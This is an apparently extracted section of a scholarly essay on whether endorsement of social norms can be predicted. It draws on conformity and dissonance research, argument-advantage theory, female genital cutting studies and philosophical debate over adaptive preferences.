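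Critics also disputed whether the experiment was a fair test. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) is the replication team's reply. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones had pointed out that students in the "no choice" group rated how free they felt near the middle of the scale on average, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Pauer and colleagues had reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the increase, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more.

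The replication team replies that nine earlier studies had reported even greater feelings of freedom in their low-choice groups, and that researchers had interpreted those studies as support for the theory. It also argues that Pauer's correlation has other explanations. For example, a student with strong views about fees may feel less free when writing against those views and also be harder to persuade. The reply is convincing about the correlation, but the objection that the low-choice group felt free has more force, because a test of choice is less sensitive when both groups feel they have some. Even so, students who had a reminder felt much freer than those who had none, and with this many participants even a small effect on attitudes should have been visible.

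The earlier evidence was weak, which is another reason to take the failure seriously. Sleegers and colleagues examined about a hundred earlier experiments of this type and found that they averaged 17 people per condition and that none was preregistered. With two groups of 17, only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more are statistically significant, so selective publication would make the published effects large even if the true effect were small. An earlier meta-analysis of induced-compliance studies did put the average effect at 0.81. The team does not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, because it tested only one of several standard experiments.

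If people change their attitudes only when they feel they complied freely, strict enforcement should convert fewer of them than gentle encouragement. The replication doesn't support this, since students who were simply instructed to write changed their attitudes as much as those who could refuse. But the students produced arguments, which a driver who pays a toll for years may never do. The students were more like Kuran's insincere supporter of import quotas, who has to keep repeating the case for them. Since the researchers measured attitudes immediately after the writing task, the experiment can't show whether the change lasted.

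### Going along with the group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often go along with a group that is obviously wrong. He asked students to say which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Everyone else in the room was secretly working for him, and on certain rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the student answered. Students agreed with the group on about a third of those rounds, though people who did the task alone rarely made a mistake.

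When Asch let students write their answers privately, errors fell by about two-thirds. Most of the conformity was therefore outward compliance, which would raise public endorsement of a norm without changing private endorsement. But some errors remained, and some students told Asch afterwards that they had thought the majority was probably right. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard later called the wish to meet other people's expectations "normative" influence and the use of other people's answers as evidence "informational" influence. Informational influence had little chance to operate in Asch's task because anyone could see the right answer. It could matter more for a question such as whether a city ought to charge drivers, where the right answer is much harder to see.

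To measure private acceptance, researchers need a judgment that people make alone, some time after learning what the group thinks. Huang, Kendrick and Yu did this in 2014. They asked participants to rate photographs of faces, showed them how a group had rated the same faces, and had them rate the photographs again after one day, three days, seven days or three months. Participants' ratings had moved toward the group's after one or three days, but the effect was gone after seven.

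This looks like a real but brief change of private opinion. It may be relevant to Laurin's finding that Americans warmed to Trump's presidency, because her last survey also took place within three days of the event. But judging how attractive a face is differs from judging whether a policy is right, and participants saw the group's opinion only once. Someone who lives under a norm sees evidence of what others think nearly every day, which could renew the effect before it fades.

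### When the new approval is evidence

Approval is evidence that a practice is good only if people would have been less likely to approve had it been bad. Suppose someone who judges a new practice by her own experience has a 60% chance of approving if it is good and a 40% chance if it is bad. Her approval multiplies the odds that the practice is good by 1.5. If ten people judge it independently and all approve, the odds are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If one person judges it and nine copy her, the odds are multiplied by only 1.5, although a pollster would find ten people in favour in either case.

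Learning from what is common can be sensible. A newcomer who sees that most residents use a certain shortcut has good reason to think it works, provided that many of them discovered this for themselves. The inference gets weaker as more people rely on it, because each person who approves because others do adds to the count without adding information. It is also weaker when people cannot abandon the practice. The survival of an old medical treatment is some evidence in its favour if patients were free to give it up, but the survival of an old tax is little evidence that taxpayers found it worthwhile, because they had to pay it.

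Approval that comes from defending the system gives no such evidence, since people with that motive would support the toll in a city that had one and free roads in a city that did not. The same is true of approval that comes from rationalising what one has had to do. Self-persuasion is more complicated, because an argument may be good however a person came to think of it. But in the tuition experiment the researchers chose which side the students would argue, so the shift in opinion shows only that a case can be made for higher fees. Learning more would require asking another group to argue for lower fees and comparing how far each group moved. Outward compliance is not even evidence of what people think.

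Private acceptance of a group's view can also fail this test, if people accept the view because agreeing is safer. *Why Do People (Not) Engage in Social Distancing?* offers a speculative evolutionary hypothesis about how this could happen. Someone on the losing side of a dispute once risked ostracism or even death, so people may have evolved to treat the majority's behaviour as a guide to what is moral. If so, they would sincerely approve of whatever the majority did, even if it had no good reason to do it.

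## Can endorsement under an untried norm be predicted?

A poll can't show how many people would approve of a practice under a different norm, so any forecast has to add assumptions about how people would respond to the change.

Suppose 80 of 100 people approve of a practice under norm N, and everyone answers honestly. Fifty of the 80 hold a kind of conviction that persists nine times in ten when the norm changes, so 45 of them would still approve under norm N′. Nobody knows how the other 30 would respond. Of the 20 who disapprove, ten are firm and ten might change their minds.

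| Group | People | Fewest who would approve under N′ | Most who would approve under N′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve with lasting conviction | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Approve, response unknown | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Disapprove firmly | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Disapprove, response unknown | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 85 |

Approval under N′ could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. The range is 40 points wide because we don't know how 40 in every 100 people would respond, and polling a larger sample would not narrow it. If we learned that exactly 20 of the 30 uncertain approvers would stop approving, the range would narrow to between 55% and 65%.

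The lower limit also depends on an assumption. If only 70% of such convictions lasted, the range would run from 35% to 75%, and with no assumptions it would run from 0% to 100%. Economists call this approach partial identification. Charles Manski, who developed much of it, recommends reporting the whole range instead of adding doubtful assumptions to get a single number.

### People who have lived under the other norm

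Researchers can narrow the range by looking at a place that already has N′. If 80% of people approve of a practice in a country that requires it and 20% approve in a country that does not, the norm may account for some of the 60-point difference. But the second country may have dropped the practice because its people already disliked it, and the two populations probably differ in other ways.

Countries that differ on one norm often differ on many. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* measured how appropriate people around the world think it is to do things like sing on a bus or argue at a funeral. It also measured how much each society prioritises care and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. Across 71 societies, this second measure accounted for 57% of the variation in how permissive people were overall.

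Germany's division allows a fairer comparison. In 2007 Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln reported that, years after reunification, East Germans still wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did. They attributed much of the difference to life under communism and estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann later objected that the two regions had differed before the division, for example in the size of the working class and in church attendance, and that many people had left the East before the Berlin Wall went up. So even with this comparison, we can't know exactly how much communism changed people's views.

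Migration lets researchers compare people who grew up under different norms but now live under the same ones. Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal found that immigrants in Europe tended to support redistribution more if they came from countries where support for it was high. This suggests that some views persist after a change of surroundings. But migrants, like the guests in the German bistro, may choose a place whose norms already suit them. They also join a majority that already follows N′, which would not exist if a whole population had only just changed its norm.

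A temporary trial avoids these problems by putting the population itself under N′, as Stockholm did with its toll. It can show how approval changes over a few months among people who know that the old rule may return, but not what people who grow up under the new rule will think. Many norms can't be tried out at all. For example, a city can't ask its residents to regard marriage as temporary for six months.

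### Asking people to predict themselves

Hypothetical questions are easy to ask and can describe any norm, but they measure what people living under N think of an imagined N′. Their answers may be enough to predict endorsement under N′ if approval depends on facts the question can state, such as the price of a toll and how the city would spend the money. The answers are less useful if approval would depend on new habits, on what people's neighbours came to think, or on arguments they have not yet heard.

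Researchers can also ask people directly whether their attitudes would change, but people seem to underestimate how much they will. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more past change than others of the same age predicted for the future. They may have exaggerated their past changes. For personality, but not for values, the researchers could check this against data from people who had taken the same test twice, about a decade apart, and those people's scores had changed more than people predicted.

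These studies concern ordinary ageing, not a change of norm, but they are a reason to doubt a respondent who insists that she would approve of a practice under any norm. If we count everyone who says this as having a lasting conviction, we will probably set the lower limit of the range too high.

### Which convictions last

How strongly people connect an attitude with their moral beliefs may help predict how long it will last. In five studies, psychologists asked 1,395 people for their views on 19 topics, including alcohol, gun control and same-sex marriage, and asked them again between a few days and two months later. People also rated how far each view reflected their moral beliefs. The views they rated as more moral were more stable. If two people's first answers differed by ten points, their later answers differed by about 8.5 points on average when both saw the issue as unusually moral,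 and by about 7.3 points when both saw it as less of a moral issue than most people did.

The effect depended on whether the individual regarded the topic as moral, not on whether people in general did. It remained after the psychologists accounted for other features of the attitude, such as how certain people were. But it varied between topics and was reversed for a few, including coffee and recycling. More importantly, no norm changed during these studies. They show that moral attitudes are more stable under N, but estimating the "nine times in ten" in the example would require following people through a change of norm.

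Moral judgments also change when the norm stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas over whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and repeated the questions about a week later. On average, 14% of the answers moved from one side of the scale to the other. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one judgment.

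Few of these changes seem to have come from careful thought. In a third round, people who had changed an answer were more likely than others to change it again. People who said reflection or discussion had changed their minds made fewer than a fifth of the changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that some of the instability may be measurement error, since people may take imaginary dilemmas less seriously than real ones.

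This instability need not affect a forecast for a whole population. If 80 of 100 people approve and seven on each side change their minds, approval remains at 80%. But the instability makes it harder to identify which individuals have lasting convictions. A researcher who follows people through a change of norm also needs a comparison group whose norm stays the same, or she may mistake ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the change.

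### Which side has the better arguments

It may be possible to predict which way a population's opinion will move without knowing which individuals will change their minds. Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling have developed a theory that does this by comparing the arguments on each side. In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (2022), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling explain that arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty carry weight with almost everyone, whereas arguments about loyalty, authority and purity mainly persuade conservatives. An opinion that is easier to defend with the widely accepted arguments has an "argument advantage", and the theory predicts that it will spread.

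To measure the advantage, researchers ask people which arguments could support each side of an issue, including the side they reject. If someone says that two of the four widely accepted kinds of argument support a proposal and one supports rejecting it, the proposal's advantage is 2/4 − 1/4, or 0.25. The researchers average these scores across everyone they ask.

A simple model shows how the advantage could change opinion. In it, half of 1,000 liberals and half of 1,000 conservatives support a proposal that has the argument advantage. Everyone hears one argument from a randomly chosen person, who defends their own view. About 250 liberals who oppose the proposal hear an argument for it, and about 250 who support it hear an argument against it. If 20% of those opponents and 10% of those supporters change their minds, support among liberals rises by 25, to 525. Conservatives find both kinds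 of argument equally persuasive, so at first equal numbers of them switch each way.

But liberal support has now risen, so in the next round conservatives hear slightly more arguments in favour. The change in the share of conservatives who support the proposal is

d × s × q × (l − c)

where d is the chance of hearing an argument, s is the chance that an argument for the other side persuades a conservative, q is the share of liberals in the population, and l and c are the shares of liberals and conservatives who already support the proposal. Here that is 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × (0.525 − 0.5) = 0.0025, or two or three of the 1,000 conservatives. Conservatives therefore follow liberals, but more slowly.

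*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory on 33 moral issues, using survey data from 94 societies. The correlation between argument advantage and the rate of change was 0.63, so argument advantage accounted for about 40% of the variation in that rate between issues. In two smaller preregistered tests, the correlation was 0.87 across ten issues and 0.54 across 15. The table gives some of the results. Each rate of change is converted into the approval an opinion would have after ten years if it started at 50%. The countries differ from row to row.

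| Opinion | Argument advantage | Approval after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | +0.57 | 65% |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | +0.47 | 44% |
| Divorce can be justified | +0.44 | 59% |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | +0.23 | 63% |
| Adultery can be justified | +0.07 | 44% |
| Parents beating their children can be justified | −0.28 | 53% |
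| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | 41% |

The theory's prediction about immigrants' rights was clearly wrong. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration made people worry about its economic and social consequences, and the theory does not account for changes of this kind. They focus on this error, but the theory was also wrong about parents beating their children. Approval of this rose in the fuller data, although the widely accepted arguments were against it.

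A more basic problem is that the researchers measured the arguments after opinion had changed. People in a country that has debated gay rights for decades have heard the fairness argument many times, and might not have thought of it in 1980. The researchers reply that groups agree about which arguments support which side. Scores from the United States and Greece were almost identical, as were those from men and women. But agreement between groups today doesn't show that people would have given the same answers before opinion changed.

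Forecasts avoid the risk of hindsight bias. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) predicted the results of a large American survey before its 2020 data came out. They got the direction of change right for two-thirds of the issues, or three-quarters when they left out issues affected by unusual events. This is better than the half expected from guessing, but weaker than the fit to past trends. In *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, argument advantage correlated at 0.79 with the trend in support for 35 moral policies.

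Some evidence also supports the mechanism. Eriksson and colleagues found that liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold liberal moral opinions, while among conservatives the frequency of discussion made little difference. The theory predicts this, but liberals who often talk about politics may also know better what other liberals think. Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested persuasion more directly in an experiment with 375 people, reported in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*. Their results support the assumption that the widely accepted arguments are more persuasive, especially to liberals. Earlier experiments had mixed results.

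Even if the theory is right, it does not predict how people would respond to a new norm, because its equations do not include the law and custom in force. It therefore gives the same direction of change under N and N′. It could help estimate which way the 40 uncertain people in the example will lean over several decades, but not what they will think a year after the change.

A similar approach had less success with everyday manners. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compared ratings of 12 behaviours in 22 societies with ratings from about 20 years earlier. The researchers had predicted that people would become more permissive overall, stricter about inconsiderate behaviour and more tolerant of vulgarity. The first two predictions were right, but people had become less tolerant of vulgarity. The researchers suggest that people may now see vulgar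 behaviour as harming others by offending them. This explanation may be right, but the framework is harder to test if researchers can reclassify a behaviour after a prediction fails. They also give cursing as an example of a behaviour that people now judge more strictly, although its average rating in their data rose slightly.

Most of the changes were small, so a forecast of no change would have been quite accurate. The largest change was for crying, which became more acceptable in all 22 societies, by an average of 0.56 points on a six-point scale. The average rating for flirting fell by 0.34 points.

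### When small accidents decide the outcome

All of these methods assume there is a definite answer to how people would respond, but some experiments suggest the answer can depend on who speaks first. In 2019 Michael Macy and colleagues recruited several thousand Democrats and Republicans and asked them about issues on which neither party had an established position. They randomly divided participants into parallel "worlds". In some, people answered independently, while in others they could see which party's supporters had been more favourable so far.

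The parties disagreed more in the worlds where people had this information. Which party supported a proposal also varied between worlds, depending on the first few participants' answers. An observer who saw only one world might have attributed its party divisions to the parties' deeper values, although the parties had taken the opposite sides in other worlds.

Total support may have been easier to predict than which party would support a proposal. If the parties are the same size, and 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a proposal in one world but the figures are reversed in another, total support is 50% in both. An experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006 bears more directly on totals. They let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song,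 its popularity varied more between worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but how the others did was hard to predict. Opinions on moral questions may be less easily swayed than taste in songs.

A small group can also overturn a convention. In 2018 Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues paid groups of about 20 to 30 people to agree on a name for a person in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced people who always used a different one. When these people made up about a quarter of the group, the rest usually switched to the new name. Smaller minorities failed, so one or two more people could change which name a group ended up with.

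The participants earned money by matching one another and had no reason to care which name won. Changing a norm that people valued would presumably take a larger minority, and the experiment measured what people did rather than what they approved of. But if real norms change in a similar way, knowing everyone's current opinion would not be enough to predict the outcome, which would also depend on who was willing to hold out.

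### A test of prediction: female genital cutting

Female genital cutting, the removal of part or all of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons, has given researchers a chance to test a prediction about how a norm ends. In 1996 Gerry Mackie argued that families continue the practice because their daughters' marriage prospects depend on it. No family can safely stop alone, even if many would like to. But if enough families who intermarry agree to stop together, none of their daughters is at a disadvantage.

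Mackie compared female genital cutting to footbinding in China, which lasted about a thousand years and then ended within a generation in many places. Reformers had formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. If cutting works the same way, almost every family in a community would practise it or almost none would, and communities that gave it up would do so suddenly.

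Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira, in a study published in 2015. Parents may not answer questions about cutting honestly, so the researchers used henna on girls' feet as a sign that they had recently been cut. Cutting rates across the communities ranged from low to high, without the gap in the middle that Mackie's account implies. Families who practised cutting lived alongside families who did not. The researchers concluded that cutting was not a coordination norm there.

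This is strong evidence against a version of the theory in which all families are alike, but families may differ in how much they care about what others do. Suppose that in a village of 100 families, 30 would practise cutting whatever the others did, 30 never would, and 40 would do so only if at least 50 families did. Rates of 30% and 70% would both be stable. If the mix of families varied between villages, the rates could be spread across the whole range even though many families were following others.

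The families who matter may also live outside the village or have concerns other than marriage. Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues reported in 2011 that, in Senegal and the Gambia, marriage prospects were seldom the main reason for cutting and acceptance by other women mattered more. In 2017 Janet Howard and Mhairi Gibson found that mothers in five West African countries were more likely to have a daughter cut if the practice was common in their ethnic group. That fits the idea that families follow others, but families in the same ethnic group may also reach the same decision independently because they share beliefs.

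If Mackie is right, parents who already dislike cutting could abandon it together without changing their private opinion of it. If most families instead have their own reasons for cutting, someone will have to persuade them one by one, and the practice will decline gradually.

In 2020 Efferson, Vogt and Ernst Fehr used models to show that both processes can operate at once. Even when everyone is influenced by others, differences between families can stop a change from spreading. In the invented village with a rate of 70%, a campaign that recruits only from the 30 families already opposed to cutting changes nothing. If a campaign instead persuades 15 of the 40 conditional families to stop for good, the rate falls to 55% and stays there. If it persuades 25 of them, only 45 families still practise cutting. That is too few for the other 15 conditional families to continue, so the rate falls to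 30%. A survey that recorded only how many families currently practised cutting would give the same result for this village as for one where all 70 would continue whatever the others did.

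## Are preferences shaped by circumstances a worse guide to what is good for people?

Suppose the women of a village have never been able to own land, and a survey finds that they don't want to. A forecaster would ask whether they would want land if the law changed. A government considering the change also needs to know how much it can learn from their present answer about what would be good for them. This is the problem of adaptive preferences. Some philosophers think preferences formed in response to limited options deserve less weight than others, while critics reply that adapting to one's circumstances is often sensible.

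### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" in a 1982 essay, *Sour grapes*, and developed it in a book the following year. In the fable that gives the essay its title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster was criticizing the version of utilitarianism that judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. But he lost interest only because he was convinced he would never get them, so his indifference seems a poor reason for keeping them from him.

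The problem affects any measure of well-being that counts satisfied desires. A woman who wants ten things and has four of them satisfies 40% of her desires. If she stops wanting five of the six she lacks, the figure rises to 80%, although she still has the same four things.

For Elster, a preference is adaptive only if a person doesn't want an option because she believes it is out of reach. Someone who dislikes an option after trying it has learned from experience instead. The change must also happen without her directing it, or "behind the back" in Elster's words. It relieves the frustration of wanting what she can't have, and is related to cognitive dissonance. Elster adds that people typically criticize what they can't have more than they praise what they can, often change their preferences more than they need to, and may quickly change them back if the option becomes available.

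Mongin (1991), reviewing Elster's work, links this to the rule in rational choice theory that a person's ranking of two options should not reverse because a third becomes available. Someone who prefers tea to coffee when there is no juice should not switch to preferring coffee when there is juice. Mongin notes that some of Elster's examples break this rule. Breaking it shows that a person's rankings conflict, but not which ranking is the better guide to her welfare.

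Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately reshape their wants to suit their circumstances, which he calls character planning. A runner with a ruined knee might decide to take up swimming and work at enjoying it. Elster thinks she can remain fully autonomous and that her new preference lacks the fox's defect. Luc Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. For example, a man who sneers at a job he failed to get, but still admires the same features in every other job, has not thought through what he values in work.

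### Sen, Nussbaum and Jayamma

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum use the idea more broadly. Their capability approach judges how well people are doing by what they can do and be, rather than by how satisfied they feel. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes Sen's observation that a hungry, homeless and sick person may still rank high in happiness or desire-fulfilment if he has learned to have "realistic" desires. Sen concludes that neither happiness nor satisfied desire is a safe measure of well-being.

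Nussbaum's best-known case is Jayamma, an Indian woman who worked at a brick kiln. According to Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma's husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children and also did all the housework. She neither protested nor thought anyone was wronging her. She saw this as how things were and would be, and did not spend time wishing for anything else.

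Nussbaum also describes severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they seemed to feel no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they said they were cleaner now.

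Nussbaum rejects two extreme views of how such preferences should affect politics. The first, subjective welfarism, gives all existing preferences equal standing. It would imply that the women of Andhra Pradesh didn't need clean water until they began to ask for it. The second, which she calls platonism, ignores what people want and relies entirely on an independent argument about what is good. She objects that this disregards people's experience, including the fact that the women were happy with the improvements and would not have gone back.

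Her own position starts from a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and practical reason, that every government should secure for its citizens. People's desires help to identify and support the items on the list, but people are entitled to each item even if they don't want it.

### Wanting less, feeling better and expecting less

Writers on adaptive preferences often run together three changes, which the table illustrates with an invented woman whose village has no piped water.

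| What has changed | What she might say | What her answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lower desire | "I don't want piped water." | Whether she would benefit from it |
| Higher reported satisfaction | "I'm happy with my life here." | Whether she would like piped water as well |
| Changed moral judgment | "Nobody owes us piped water." | Whether she wants it, and how much she suffers without it |

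The fox wants less. Sen's poor man feels better than one would expect from his circumstances. Jayamma seems to have wanted little more than she had, but Nussbaum emphasises that she did not see her treatment as wrong. The story does not show that she was happy.

In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey argues that many of the standard examples don't involve changed preferences. Vasanti, another of Nussbaum's cases, stayed for years with an abusive husband because she thought that abuse, though painful and bad, was part of a woman's lot. Breakey points out that she never came to prefer the abuse. She hated it but had come to believe that she must put up with it. He describes this as resignation, which people may learn either from finding that nothing they do helps or from hearing that their happiness doesn't matter.

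If Breakey is right, Vasanti is no problem for a theory based on preferences, because it would count her wish to be safe and reject only her belief that the wish carried no weight. The Andhra Pradesh women fit Nussbaum's argument better, since they apparently did not know anything was missing. But a pollster who counted complaints would have missed both cases.

### Why give such preferences less weight?

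The argument for discounting adaptive preferences has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A restriction on the person's options caused her preference.
2. Preferences with that kind of cause are not autonomous, or are not closely tied to her welfare.
3. So the fact that she gets what she prefers is weak evidence that she benefits.

The first premise is often hard to establish in a particular case. LibreTexts summarises three mistakes that Serene Khader, who has written a book on adaptive preferences in international development, warns against. Observers may mistake an external obstacle for a feature of someone's psychology. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman accepts less freedom in exchange for security. Or they may fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. Jayamma's case could be an example of the first mistake. If she knew that protest would achieve nothing, her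 silence was realistic, and we can't tell from it whether she would have liked equal pay.

Even where the premise is true, it may apply to nearly everyone. People grow to like the food they were brought up on, and they aspire to careers that exist where they live. If limited options were enough to discredit a preference, almost every preference would be discredited. Nussbaum accepts that some adaptation is healthy, as when a child gives up the wish to fly like a bird. Defenders of the argument therefore have to say which kinds of influence are harmful.

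Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, offers a way to do so. He first shows why Elster's attempts fail. Being unconscious can't be what makes the fox's change of mind bad, since hunger and tiredness also produce desires without our planning them. It is also not enough that the change fits a person's higher-order preferences, her preferences about what to want. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, of a wife who would rather not wash the dishes but wishes she were an obedient woman who wanted to. Her upbringing may have produced that wish, in which case her objection to the dishes is more autonomous than the wish.

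Colburn holds that people are autonomous to the extent that they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. Covert influence undermines this. A preference is covertly influenced when its true explanation would no longer hold if the person recognised it. His example is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The customers who then want some may think they are simply in the mood for it. Similarly, the fox in the fable can't believe that the grapes are sour while recognising that he believes it only because he can't reach them.

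Colburn's test answers the objection that circumstances shape everything. A woman can know that she loves rice because she grew up with it, and still love it. But the test also excludes many of the cases that made adaptive preferences important to development policy. Jayamma could have explained her acceptance by saying that these things would not change, and that explanation did not have to stay hidden from her. Colburn also acknowledges that his argument will not persuade people who understand autonomy differently or don't value it.

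Other critics deny that the origin of a preference determines whether it is rational or autonomous. Tore Sandven argues in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) that adapting to circumstances is compatible with rationality and autonomy. Donald Bruckner proposed in 2009 that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. Breakey argues that a person can autonomously keep a preference she did not autonomously acquire. He imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make money from her. She now loves the game, and stopping her from playing would be a real loss to her.

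The difficulty for Bruckner is that people reflect with the values they already have. Friedman's wife might examine her wish to be obedient and endorse it, using standards that came from the same upbringing. Breakey answers that people would endorse only accurate and informed adaptation. He cites the Stoic philosopher Epictetus's description of girls who concentrate on their looks because men seem to value them for nothing else. These girls do not know how else they might be happy, so Breakey would not expect them to keep this preference after informed reflection. Requiring information makes the test more plausible but harder to use, since the people whose options are most restricted are also likely to know least about the alternatives.

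Amy's case also shows that people can benefit from acting on preferences that are not autonomous, since she benefits from playing tennis even if her love of it is not autonomous. Breakey goes further and argues that adapting can be good for people. Like the Stoics and Epicureans, he thinks it is unwise to cling to desires we have little chance of fulfilling. Such desires bring disappointment and anxiety, use up effort that could go elsewhere, and give power over us to anyone who can grant or refuse what we want.

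Although those benefits are a good reason for someone to stop wanting what she can't have, they are a poor reason to withhold it from her or anyone else. Breakey himself makes this distinction. If a woman who has contentedly given up the idea of a career declines a job, others should respect her decision. But she makes the fox's mistake if she concludes that careers are bad for women, including her daughters.

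How strongly Jayamma's contentment suggests that the wage system serves her well depends on how likely she would be to complain if it served her badly. Suppose that 90% of women in her position would not complain if the system served them well, and 80% would not complain if it served them badly. Her silence then multiplies the odds that the system serves her well by 90/80, or about 1.1. Among women who were free to protest, the figures might be 90% and 30%, and the same silence would multiply the odds by three. The argument's conclusion can therefore be right about Jayamma's acceptance of her wages even if it is wrong about Amy's love of tennis. Amy has plenty of experience of tennis, whereas Jayamma had no experience of equal pay.

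Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that adaptive preferences are a red herring. He thinks a theory of welfare or justice usually explains why such preferences are troubling, whereas philosophers often present the preferences as a reason to revise the theory. Suppose a woman has no wish to learn to read. If literacy is good for people whatever they want, she is missing something good, however she came to feel this way. If what is good for her depends entirely on her present preferences, she is missing nothing, and how she came to have them still makes no difference. Whether her preference is troubling depends on which theory is correct, and we need other grounds for deciding that.

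Dorsey's argument is persuasive about what makes a life go well, but a preference can also be evidence of what would be good for someone. A doctor whose patient reports no pain will want to know whether the patient has taken morphine, even though the morphine is not part of the injury. Similarly, someone who thinks that welfare consists in happiness still has a reason to ask how the woman came to have no interest in reading, because the answer affects how likely she would be to enjoy it.

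### Flourishing or autonomy?

Khader and Rosa Terlazzo have each tried to repair the concept. Under Khader's test, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing, and we do not think people would have formed it in better conditions. Khader deliberately keeps "basic flourishing" vague, because cultures agree more about the minimum for a decent life than about the best life. She also wants development workers to discuss the test and look for a remedy with the people concerned.

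Theories of this kind are perfectionist: they hold that some things are good for people whether or not people want them. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, argues that such theories can't show people all the respect they are owed. She distinguishes two forms of respect. The first is leaving people free to live by their own convictions. Nussbaum does this by asking governments to provide opportunities without requiring anyone to use them, so someone who has enough food may still fast for religious reasons. The second is treating people as authorities on their own good. Terlazzo thinks a state fails to do this when it declares certain capabilities essential to a human life, because it tells citizens who have thought carefully and disagree that they have misunderstood their own lives.

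Terlazzo illustrates this with two American documents. The Constitution gives each state two senators, which people can accept as a rule for living together without thinking it morally true. The Declaration of Independence announces that all men are created equal, and so implies that some citizens have false moral beliefs. The example may not help her case, because few people would want a state to stop affirming equality to spare the feelings of those who deny it. She allows that other duties can sometimes outweigh this kind of respect, and mentions the German state's duty to protect the people whom neo-Nazis target.

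In later work, Terlazzo set out her own test, which is based on autonomy. A preference is not adaptive if the person has kept it after reflecting on it with valuable alternatives available. The content of the preference doesn't matter, so if a woman with such alternatives decided after careful thought to fast until her health suffered, her preference would not be adaptive.

A test that looks only at autonomy can classify harmless preferences as adaptive. Suppose a boy whose family could not afford a musical instrument grows up to love singing. He never had the alternatives that the test requires, but his love of singing is no cause for concern. Khader's test does not count it as adaptive, because singing is consistent with flourishing. Some philosophers would combine the two tests and call a preference adaptive only if it is both harmful and not autonomous. Under that definition, neither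 the singer's preference nor that of the woman who fasts is adaptive.

All these tests are hard to apply to someone like Jayamma. Applying Khader's third condition means forecasting what someone would endorse in different circumstances, which is difficult even for a whole population. Terlazzo's test requires people to have had real alternatives, so it can't show what a woman who has never had any would choose.

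Reformers can often avoid deciding whether people's preferences are defective. They can build a school or a well, and villagers who don't want to use it can stay away. The charge of disrespect is stronger when there isn't enough money for every project. If the villagers ask for a temple and officials build a well instead because they have classified the request as adaptive, the officials have overruled them.

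### Disability

Many people without disabilities expect a serious disability to make life much worse. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported interviews with 153 disabled people, in which 54% of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. One response is that these people have adapted, so their reports are weak evidence of how good their lives are.

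The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in a 2009 article and in her book *The Minority Body* (2016), argues that this response begs the question. If disabled people's satisfaction is suspect because they can't choose to be non-disabled, then so is the satisfaction of women and gay people, most of whom can't choose to be otherwise. Yet we don't tell a woman who is glad to be a woman that she has merely adapted. If disabled people's satisfaction is suspect because disability is bad for people, the critic has assumed the claim that disabled people dispute in their testimony.

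Barnes thinks disability is a difference that does not by itself make people worse off, although prejudice and badly designed surroundings often do. She accepts that oppressed people can have adaptive preferences, but argues that we need independent grounds for thinking a condition harmful before we dismiss what people say about it. Such grounds are easy to find in Jayamma's case, because the men at the kiln earned more for lighter work.

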